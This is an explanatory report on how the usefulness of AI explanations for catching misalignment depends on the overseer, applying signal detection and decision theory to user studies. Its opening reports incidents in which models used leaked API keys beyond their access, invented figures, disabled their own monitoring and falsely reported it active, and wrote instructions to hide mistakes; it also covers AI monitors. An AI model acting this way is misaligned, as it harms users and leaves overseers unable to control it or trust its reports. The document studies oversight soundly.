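# How the usefulness of AI explanations for catching misalignment depends on the overseer

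## What does it mean for an explanation to help someone oversee an AI system?

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Overseers rarely see all of the system's work. More often they have an output and some account of where it came from, such as a paragraph of reasons or a log of steps. The hope is that an overseer who knows why the system did something can better judge whether it should have. Sometimes explanations do help in this way, but sometimes they only make the overseer more willing to approve whatever the system produced, including bad work. The result depends a good deal on who the overseer is.

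In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on misbehaving models. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of these incidents, in which an internal model had to answer questions about earnings figures. The model tried to sign up for disposable email accounts, searched public code repositories for leaked API keys (passwords that programs use to log in to online services), and used one that it found. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.

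That happened inside OpenAI. Suppose a similar agent, sold as a product, does the same for a customer and then reports that the task is finished, with a neat table of earnings and a paragraph on its method.

### Five overseers of one task

The customer sees the numbers, the paragraph and perhaps some links, and will spend a few minutes deciding whether to use the table. Accepting invented figures and investing based on them would be a worse mistake than doubting good figures, which would only lead them to spend time looking the numbers up.

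An engineer at the firm that runs the agent decides whether its work can go out and whether the agent needs repair. The engineer can open the log, which lists every search and every login, but the log is long, other jobs are waiting, and the engineer probably has an hour at most. If the engineer passes this run, the agent may use other people's keys in the next thousand runs too. Holding up sound work is also a mistake, and employers tend to notice it sooner than they notice that a bad run was passed.

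An auditor treats this one table only as evidence about the model, and has to decide, before release or after an incident, whether the model tends to behave this way. The auditor may have days or weeks, can test the model on many variants of the task, and may have access to its internal workings. The error to worry about is missing this tendency and clearing the model.

A monitoring program decides, while the agent works, whether to block an action or call a human. The monitor is now commonly another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. To prevent harm, it must react before the action takes effect, though some monitors work with a delay. One at OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of records of coding agents' work and flagged misbehaviour within 30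 minutes, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news report. Missing a theft of credentials can do serious harm, but at that volume false alarms also take up a lot of time, since people have to read them.

The last overseer is the regulator, who decides whether the firm may keep selling the agent and on what terms. Regulators mostly see documents, many of them written by the firm, and may take months to decide. If they accept a reassuring report about an unsafe product, they expose every customer at once, while wrongly rejecting a safe one keeps a useful product off the market.

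All five are overseers, which here means any person, institution or program that judges an AI system's behaviour and can accept it, reject it or act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate human activity, partly in response to laws that require it. They sort oversight by timescale. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. The customer, engineer and monitor mainly do real-time oversight, the auditor systemic oversight and the regulator compliance oversight, though an engineer who repairs the agent is doing systemic oversight.

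Gaube and colleagues also name three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cue must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. In the earnings case, monitoring can fail at any of the three. The customer never sees the login, the engineer has it on file but may scroll past it, and a regulator may read that the agent "used external credentials" and assume this is routine. An explanation that fixes one of these failures may not fix the other two.

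### Misalignment and ordinary mistakes

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers or users did not intend. Using a stranger's key and presenting invented figures as findings both fit this definition, but copying a figure from the wrong column would have been a mistake. According to Constantin, OpenAI uses the word in a similar but broader sense, for failures to follow human values and safety goals. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, covers monitorability, the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It makes a similar distinction, listing mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as separate things a good monitor should catch.

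Mistakes are not always easy to distinguish from misalignment. Bureau of AI's *Five AI Boundary Mistakes That Undermine Control Trust*, a governance site's commentary, describes two OpenAI agents that switched off the systems monitoring them. One had misread an instruction and muted its own alerts, which looks like a mistake with an alarming result. The other removed its monitoring during a software migration and then falsely reported that the monitoring was still active. An observer cannot tell whether that report was a mistake or something worse without knowing what produced it, but it would have misled an engineer in either case.

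A careful reader can often find a model's innocent error in its account of its work, but a misaligned model's account may be part of the misbehaviour. In another of the OpenAI cases, a model in training wrote instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so. Most experiments with human overseers use ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer to a quiz question or a bad diagnosis. Their results apply to misalignment only to the extent that misaligned output leaves similar traces, which is a large assumption when the model conceals things.

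### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here means any information an overseer receives about why a model did something or how the model works. This broad definition covers some very different kinds of information.

Highlighted inputs mark the words, pixels or numbers that most affected an output. They usually come from a second, simpler calculation made afterwards. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critique of the field, that such approximations often misstate what the original model computed. Written reasons are the model's own justification of its answer, like the paragraph on method under the earnings table. Sources are the documents an answer cites. They allow a check only if they exist independently of the model, which is not always the case. Some of the OpenAI models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting services so that they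 could cite it.

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI developers and institutes, argues that overseers can search this text for intent to misbehave, but concedes that some misbehaviour will be missed. A procedural trace looks similar but differs in origin and purpose. Chen, Zheng and colleagues use the term in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) for an account of the steps and checks a model claims to have carried out, presented with its answer. For example, "I cross-checked the figures against two filings" is a procedural trace even if the model did no cross-checking.

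Descriptions of internal activity come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the components inside a neural network combine to produce its behaviour. They are useful mainly to auditors with access to the model. System-level reports describe a whole model or deployment rather than individual answers. They include test summaries, incident disclosures and safety cases, which AISI defines as structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context.

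Two properties apply to all of these. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what drove the model's behaviour, and verifiability is how well it lets the reader check the answer independently. For example, a link to a genuine company filing may let the reader see that the model's figure is false without revealing anything about how the model reached it.

### Trust, agreement and detection

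An explanation helps someone oversee an AI system if it improves detection, the ability to reject flawed outputs while accepting sound ones. When a company announces that explanations improved oversight, it may only mean that users reported more confidence in the system (trust) or accepted more of its outputs (agreement). Both can easily rise while detection gets worse. For example, a customer who finds an earnings table more credible because of the explanation beneath it will accept the table more readily and is less likely to catch its errors.

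Afroogh and colleagues trace much of explainable AI as an organised field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which made user trust its central objective. Trust is a reasonable aim if the system deserves it, but it is a poor measure of whether an overseer will notice when the system doesn't.

Accepting an AI's output when it is wrong is usually called overreliance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes people who rely on automated systems so heavily that they fail to detect erroneous or unfair outputs. It also cites operators who did catch a system's errors, and calls the research on human oversight mixed. Any fair measure has to count rejections of correct outputs as well as overreliance, because an overseer who rejects everything never overrelies but is useless.

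### Measuring detection

Signal detection theory, which began in the study of perception, does this. A hit is a flawed output that the overseer rejects, a miss is a flawed output that the overseer accepts, and a false alarm is a sound output that the overseer rejects. The hit rate H is the share of flawed outputs rejected, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs rejected.

The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. In the basic model, these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for sound outputs and another, further towards the suspicious end, for flawed ones. The overseer rejects every output that seems more suspicious than a cut-off. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), as the distance between the centres of the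 curves in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the two centres.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to recover them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas follow from placing the centre of the sound curve at −d′/2, the centre of the flawed curve at +d′/2 and the cut-off at c. Then z(H) equals d′/2 − c and z(F) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

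A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling flawed work from sound work. A lower c means the overseer needs weaker evidence of a flaw to reject the work. Comparing values of c across papers requires checking the sign, because papers differ on which response counts as positive. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, as this report does, but *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a negative c for a tendency to accept.

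Suppose an overseer reviews 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs with no explanation, then reviews comparable sets with one of two hypothetical explanations, X and Y.

| | Flawed outputs rejected | Flawed outputs missed | Sound outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Explanation X | 45 | 55 | 10 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Explanation Y | 75 | 25 | 20 | 1.52 | 0.08 |

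A vendor could honestly advertise that X has halved false alarms, but d′ has hardly changed. An overseer with no explanation who became lenient enough to reject only 10 sound outputs would still catch about 43 flawed ones, compared with 45 for an overseer using X. Nearly all of X's effect is to make the overseer accept more outputs, which has also raised misses from 40 to 55.

Y, by contrast, improves detection, because the overseer catches 15 more flawed outputs without rejecting any more sound ones. To catch 75 flawed outputs without Y, the overseer would have to become suspicious enough to reject about 34 sound ones as well.

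When overseers rate how suspicious a case is rather than just answering yes or no, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed case gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect overseer scores 1. It doesn't depend on where the cut-off for flagging a case is set. Assuming the equal-width bell curves above, the overseer would score about 0.78 with no explanation, 0.79 with X and 0.86 with Y.

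X is invented, but experiments have shown the same pattern. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group worked unaided. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence with no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before declaring a theme present. Compared with the unaided group, c was 0.19 lower with the recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion close to the unaided group's, but took 48.5 seconds per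 decision, compared with 28.9 for the group given only a recommendation.

A hit in this study means finding a theme that is really there, so the shift is towards saying "yes, it's there" and cannot be read as deference to the AI, which sometimes recommended "no". Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as prone to the shift as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. A sample of lay participants seems too limited to support that conclusion. The separation between d′ and c is better supported. The direction of the shift can also vary. When Chen and colleagues used AI reviewers as overseers, longer procedural traces made some of the reviewers more suspicious.

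### When flaws are rare

Half the outputs in the worked example are flawed, but real overseers seldom face such a high proportion. Suppose instead that one output in a hundred is flawed, and an overseer reviews 10,000 of them with explanation Y. The overseer rejects 75 of the 100 flawed outputs and 20% of the 9,900 sound ones, or 1,980. Only 75 of the 2,055 rejections are correct, about 4%. The overseer is as skilled as before, but most rejections are now wrong because sound outputs far outnumber flawed ones.

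Accuracy is also a bad measure of oversight when the cases that should be caught are rare. The overseer makes 2,020 errors in the 10,000 cases with no explanation and 2,005 with Y, which looks like a negligible improvement. With X, the errors fall to 1,045. But an overseer who approves everything unread makes only 100 errors and is 99% accurate. Scoring overseers by accuracy on realistic traffic will therefore favour explanations that make people agree with the AI.

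Sometimes agreeing more is the right policy. In the model of *Beyond AI advice*, no leaning either way works best when human and AI are about equally accurate, and a leaning towards acceptance pays when the AI is the more accurate of the two. How far to lean depends on how common flaws are and on what each error costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out in adapting the standard theory. If correct decisions cost nothing, the overseer should reject an output once the impression it makes is β times as likely to come from flawed work as from sound work, where

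β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the share of outputs that are flawed. The matching criterion is c = ln β / d′. With one flaw in a hundred and equal costs, β is 99. A reader of Y should then set c at about 3 and would catch roughly one flawed output in a hundred, which is close to not looking at all. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, β is 1 and c is 0. The same reader should now reject about 78% of flawed outputs and put up with rejecting 22% of sound ones.

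So the overseers of the earnings agent could read the same explanation with the same skill and rightly set different thresholds for raising an alarm. A higher d′ helps all of them. If Y's reader allowed a false-alarm rate of only 10%, the hit rate would still be 59%, compared with 45% for X. But a shift in c may help one overseer and harm another, depending on how bad misses and false alarms would be for each.

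People who build monitors face this trade-off. In 2026, AISI wrote a monitor to find cheating by models in its own tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that staff had identified by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI treated the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Even if only 4% of rejections are right, they can still be useful if a rejection leads to a second review rather than a final verdict. The proportion of flawed outputs is nearly four times as high among the rejected outputs as in the original traffic. A second reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates would also reject about 56 of the 75 flawed outputs and 396 of the 1,980 sound ones, so about 12% of the outputs rejected twice would be flawed. This assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent, which is doubtful if both have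 read the same misleading explanation.

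## Why does the same explanation help one overseer and not another?

An explanation can improve an overseer's judgement only if it supplies something the overseer lacked or would not have worked out. Two people who read the same paragraph about the earnings table may lack different things. The customer has never seen the agent's log, while the engineer has the log but no time to read it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the facts are uncertain, to turn this idea into quantities that researchers can estimate.

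### What an explanation is worth to an ideal reader

Guo and colleagues begin by describing the decision. The state is what the overseer doesn't know, such as whether the agent invented its figures. The actions are the available choices, here accepting or rejecting the table. A utility function scores each combination of action and state, in the simplest case 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. A prior gives the probability of each state before the overseer looks at anything. The signal is whatever the overseer sees before acting, which may include the model's input, its output and an explanation.

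They then imagine an ideal reader, who knows how often each signal goes with each state, updates the prior correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. This reader's average score is the benchmark for the signal:

R(signal) = the average, over all the signals that might appear, of the expected utility of the best action given that signal

With no signal, the ideal reader must treat every case alike and scores R(nothing). The value of the information is the difference between that score and the benchmark, which is the ideal reader's score with the signal. Nobody who sees only the same signal can beat the benchmark on average.

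Proposition 1 in the paper concerns explanations that a fixed procedure computes from the model's input and output. Such an explanation has no value to an ideal reader who already has both, because that reader has unlimited ability to calculate and could run the procedure unaided. Seeing the explanation doesn't change the reader's beliefs about the state, so it doesn't change the best action or its expected utility. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, who showed that a signal that can be produced from another without further knowledge of the state is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision.

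A corollary is that an ideal reader who has all of the model's input gains nothing even from the model's answer. Real people do gain from answers and explanations, so the gain must come from information they had but failed to extract.

Guo and colleagues describe several ways a reader can fall short of the ideal. A misinformed reader perceives the evidence imprecisely, like an engineer skimming a log, and benefits if the explanation is easier to relate to the truth than the evidence is. A misoptimising reader has the right beliefs but chooses erratically, perhaps for lack of time, and benefits if the explanation shows when to trust the model's answer. An uninformed reader doesn't know how the evidence or the model's answers relate to the truth. This reader therefore can't judge an explanation, and benefits only if it states the conclusion directly, for example as a probability that the answer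 is correct.

Proposition 1 doesn't cover every explanation that overseers receive. It assumes that the reader has the whole input and output, but the customer doesn't have the log. It also assumes that the input and output determine the explanation, which isn't always true. A link to a company filing adds a document that was in neither. A chain of thought can differ between two runs that give the same answer to the same question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so it may contain information about one run that the question and answer don't.

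Guo and colleagues treat summaries of a model's internal computations as explanations that the input and output determine. That is reasonable when the model is known, because an ideal reader could reproduce its computations. But an auditor usually doesn't know what the model learned in training, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons. In the simulated audit by Guo and colleagues, the unknown state is which of two models is being used. If the internal activity differs between the two, the proof no longer holds, and a description of that activity can help even an ideal reader.

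### Three values of an explanation

The theoretic value is R(case) − R(nothing), where the case is all the evidence an overseer could have. It doesn't depend on the explanation, but it shows how much an explanation could add at most. For example, with one flaw in a hundred and all errors counted equally, no explanation can add more than 0.01 to the score for approving everything. Researchers can also split the theoretic value into the part that an ideal reader would get from the explanation alone and the part that still requires the rest of the case.

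The human-complementary value is R(case) − R(the overseer's own decision). To estimate it, researchers collect decisions people make without the explanation and calculate how well an ideal reader could do using only those decisions. The gap between that score and the benchmark, R(case), is the room for improvement. It is smaller for experts, because their unaided decisions already reflect more of the useful information in the case.

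The behavioural value is how much showing the explanation changes people's actual scores, ideally measured in a randomised experiment. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by treating every case alike, which Guo and colleagues regard as a sign of a badly designed task.

In a medical demonstration, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to study the decision whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy scored 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any information. They tested four common kinds of explanation, two that scored parts of the image by importance and two that showed similar patients. Read alone, the explanations had far less value than 0.12. They also added little to the doctors' decisions,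 although Guo and colleagues inferred those decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports and did not observe doctors using the explanations.

### One summary and four readers

Suppose that half of an agent's runs are flawed, that the full log shows which ones, and that the overseer scores 1 for each right decision and 0 for each wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect reading of the log scores 1, so the log's theoretic value is 0.5. The overseer also gets a short summary that labels each run flawed or sound. The label is right for 80% of flawed runs and 80% of sound runs.

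| Overseer | Right without the summary | Human-complementary value | Right with the summary | Behavioural value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read the log | 50% | 50 points | 80% | +30 points |
| Reads the log perfectly | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Reads it with 90% accuracy, always follows the summary | 90% | 10 points | 80% | −10 points |
| Reads it with 90% accuracy, follows the summary only when unsure | 90% | 10 points | 96% | +6 points |

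The two 90% readers are equally skilled. Suppose each is certain, and right, in about 80 cases out of 100 and guesses at the other 20, getting 10 of them right. A reader who always follows the summary overrides their correct judgements as well as their guesses. A reader who uses it only for the 20 uncertain cases gets 16 of them right instead of 10, if the summary is as accurate on those cases as on the rest. So the summary can help these overseers only if they know when they are guessing.

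Even for an ideal reader, the summary's usefulness also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Among the runs that the summary labels sound, 20% are flawed. If accepting a flawed run does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, accepting 100 of these runs does 200 units of harm and rejecting them does 80. A reader with no other information should then reject every run regardless of its label, which makes the summary useless. In this example, the summary is useful only when neither kind of error does more than four times as much harm as the other. A customer who stands to lose a moderate amount might find it helpful, but an engineer responsible for preventing credential theft would need something more accurate.

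### Random highlighting and the trouble with accuracy

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Unaided, people were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. A simple classifier was right on 87% of the reviews. People who saw its label for each review were right 61.9% of the time. Adding two similar reviews as examples raised accuracy to 69.7%, and adding a heatmap, which shaded the ten words the classifier weighted most heavily, raised it to 72.5%. Another group saw the label with ten words highlighted at random.

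Guo and colleagues estimate a gain over the label alone of 10 percentage points for heatmaps (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and 8 for examples (4 to 11). Random highlighting also produced a gain, of 7 points (3 to 10).

Highlighting ten random words in a review gives the reader no new information about the review or about why the classifier chose its label. Lai and Tan's figures suggest that scores rose because people followed the label more often. They followed it 73.4% of the time with random highlighting and 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps, both significantly more often than with the label alone. The classifier was much better at the task than they were, so any highlighting that made them agree with it more often would raise their scores.

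By a rough calculation, blind agreement could account for about nine of the nearly eleven points that heatmaps added. If people with heatmaps followed 78.7% of the labels with no idea which ones were wrong, they would be right about 71% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 from following correct labels, plus 0.213 × 0.13 from rejecting wrong ones). Their actual score was 72.5%.

On the same assumption, people who saw only the label followed it about 66% of the time and so rejected 34% of the wrong labels, while those with heatmaps rejected only 21%. Accuracy rose by more than ten points, yet people probably caught fewer of the classifier's mistakes. People did better with real heatmaps than with random ones, which Lai and Tan take as evidence that they learned something from the real ones. They may have, but greater agreement with the classifier doesn't establish that, and people with real heatmaps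 did not follow correct labels significantly more often than wrong ones. People were easily swayed in other ways too, and followed the classifier more when told it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy.

Behavioural value measured as accuracy therefore includes any extra deference that an explanation produces, and can't stand in for hits and false alarms.

The other experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), gave a very different result. It studied 1,626 people on three tasks, using cases chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Guo and colleagues re-analysed two of the tasks, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Compared with showing only the AI's answer and its confidence, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.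 Guo and colleagues find that most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured. They argue that a pilot study without explanations could have predicted that the explanations would fail.

Bansal and colleagues found another reason for the small averages in the original study. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. People agreed with the AI more, as they did with the hotel reviews, but here the AI was no more accurate than they were, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. An average near zero can therefore hide a loss in error detection. Both experiments used ordinary classification errors, not misalignment.

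### The cost of checking

People may also fail to extract information because they decide it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the mistakes it would avoid, often without noticing. Someone given an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer, or simply accept it. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough.

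If an AI is wrong in one case out of five, a reliable check raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 100%, so the check is worth a fifth of the value of a right answer. When checking takes more effort than that is worth, accepting the AI's answer unchecked is a sensible policy, even though it guarantees some overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

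People given only a suggestion accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the path made no reliable difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on hard ones, which took the most work to solve alone. People overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation when the researchers wrote out the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which is a lot of work to follow through a large maze.

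In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent, as the account predicts. The last study measured how much people valued explanations by letting them give up part of their pay to get one. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

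These results are good evidence that overreliance responds to effort and reward and isn't simply a fixed habit. They are weaker evidence about real explanations, because every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible fault, whereas a model that invents figures can describe a plausible method. The account also implies that people will reasonably stop checking reliable agents unless an error would have serious consequences for them personally. If only one output in a hundred is flawed, a check is worth, on average, a hundredth of the reward for a right answer.

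### Decisions that effort cannot settle

The maze studies suggest that explanations help most when tasks are hard. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 online participants to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, including closely related ones such as physician and surgeon. Everyone saw an AI's suggestion, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

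To measure difficulty, the researchers looked at how much people disagreed when they classified the biographies without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share of people choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if answers spread evenly over the five professions. A biography on which 84% of people agree scores 0.2. The 14 biographies scored between 0.1 and 0.66.

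On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw only the answers. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the group with highlights accepted wrong answers slightly more often. Even on easy biographies, both groups did worse than people who had no AI suggestion.

The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the wrong answer (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). The researchers also divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and compared each with unaided decisions. In that analysis, the harm done by the AI did not differ significantly between people with and without highlights. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between biographies, so a few unusual biographies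 among the 14 could have strongly influenced the results.

Still, the contrast with the mazes makes sense, because difficulty means something different in each paper. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can see that a path crosses a wall. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, and more effort may not resolve the ambiguity. Highlights show which words influenced the AI, but a reader needs some idea of the right answer to recognise that those words are poor evidence for a conclusion.

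An overseer of the earnings agent could face both problems. Finding one suspicious login in a long log mostly takes effort, and an explanation that points to the line would help almost anyone. Deciding whether the agent had permission to use that key requires knowledge of the firm's access rules. An engineer who knows them can judge it at once, but the customer could not, however long they studied the line.

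### Must an explanation be verifiable?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general rule for results like these: explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In a maze, the paper's main example, finding a path may take a long search, but checking a proposed path only requires following it. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

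The same format can pass or fail this test depending on the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted words in a film review can't verify that the review is positive, because the next sentence may reverse their meaning. An explanation can also show that one solution fails without showing whether another exists. For example, a path that crosses a wall doesn't solve the maze, but the maze may still have a solution.

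Fok and Weld judge success by a demanding standard called complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They list 29 combinations of study and task, and judge that the explanations did not enable verification in 24 of them. Twenty-one of these failed to reach complementary performance. In the other three, the explanation may have contributed nothing, since people did as well without it. In the remaining five combinations, the explanations enabled verification, and all five reached complementary performance. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and five successes is a small number.

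Even a perfect way to check an AI's answers helps some people more than others. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers people can verify without error. People accept its correct answers and solve the remaining problems themselves, which raises accuracy from 80% to 82% for one person and from 50% to 55% for another. A measure of overreliance would show no difference between them, because both accept only the AI's correct answers.

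On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A document that proves a model's answer is still proof even if the model guessed the answer first and found the document afterwards. And a faithful list of the numbers inside a large model could be useless to someone deciding whether to accept its answer. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that explanations of a model's workings may be useful for debugging and audits.

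Guo and colleagues object that verifiability matches usefulness only when an explanation reveals the state directly. An explanation can also be useful because it correlates with errors or helps the overseer interpret other evidence. Suppose the firm behind the earnings agent adds a note that the agent often invents figures when it can't open a filing. The note doesn't verify any particular table, but an engineer who reads it knows what to look for in the log. In principle, Guo and colleagues' method can measure how useful such a note is and test whether verifiable explanations are more useful.

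The objection is correct, but it weakens the verifiability claim less than it first appears to. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and count an explanation as helpful if it makes checking easier. They also allow that an explanation can expose a fatal flaw, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, because models can be wrong for plausible reasons, and a bad reason doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

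For misalignment, verifiable explanations have an advantage that neither paper discusses. When an explanation is useful only because it tends to accompany errors, researchers have to estimate the benchmark from past cases, and that benchmark no longer applies if the model learns to write the kind of explanation that usually accompanies sound work. A genuine filing that contradicts the table is still evidence against it, however the model behaves. But the overseer has to verify whatever could be misaligned, which may be the agent's conduct as well as its answer. If the agent had used the stolen key to find the correct figures, a link to the filing would have confirmed the table but would not have exposed the theft. That link might be enough for a customer who cares only about the figures, but not for the auditor, who needs to know how the agent got them.

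### Role or capacity?

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes the people who use interpretable machine learning by what they know, the contexts in which that knowledge arises, and their long-term goals. It breaks those goals down into shorter-term objectives and specific tasks. This allows a finer choice of explanations than having one kind for customers, another for engineers and another for regulators. For example, a doctor and a patient might need the same explanation for one task and different ones for another.

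This approach fits the experiments above better than sorting people by role alone. Nearly all the participants were online workers with no special training, yet the effect of explanations ranged from a gain of ten points on hotel reviews to almost nothing on beer reviews. In the maze studies, people from the same pool relied on the AI more or less depending on the size of the maze, the format of the path and the bonus. How much people could already do, how much work a check required and what they gained from being right all varied across these experiments, while their role stayed nearly constant and so cannot explain the differences.

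Personality was not a good predictor either. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected people who enjoy demanding mental work to respond differently to explanations on hard mazes, but found no reliable evidence that they did.

Role still matters, because it often determines what overseers can access, how much time they have and how serious their mistakes would be. But two engineers can differ more from each other than either does from a well-informed customer, for example if only one engineer knows which credentials the agent is allowed to use.

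None of these experiments compares roles directly. A fair test would give customers and engineers the same explanation, first under their usual conditions and then with the same evidence, time and penalties for error. If capacity predicts an explanation's usefulness better than role does, most of the difference between the groups should disappear in the second round, and any remaining difference should depend on how well each person could judge the cases unaided.

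## Do explanations help lay users notice when an AI is wrong?

On average, explanations seem to make little difference. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in which people worked on a task with an AI's help. The experiments were reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, which puts experiments with different scoring on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

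People helped by an AI outperformed people working alone by an average effect size of 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the human or the AI alone. Adding an explanation didn't significantly change either result. The average gain over people working alone was 0.62 with an explanation (142 effect sizes) and 0.65 without one (228 effect sizes).

This comparison is limited evidence of whether lay users catch errors. It mostly compares different experiments, so tasks and participants vary along with the explanations. The participants include doctors and students as well as paid online workers. The scores also measure overall performance, which can stay level while people catch fewer errors, as Bansal and colleagues found.

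Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This apparent reversal of the earlier result is tentative, because the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The analysis also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the baseline is people working without AI rather than people given AI advice without explanations. As with the hotel reviews, the gain may only reflect greater agreement with a more accurate AI. Testing whether people notice errors requires experiments that report results separately for right and wrong advice.

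### Written reasons, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though nobody told the participants. Some responses gave only the answer, and others added a paragraph of reasons, three clickable sources, or both. Every participant saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

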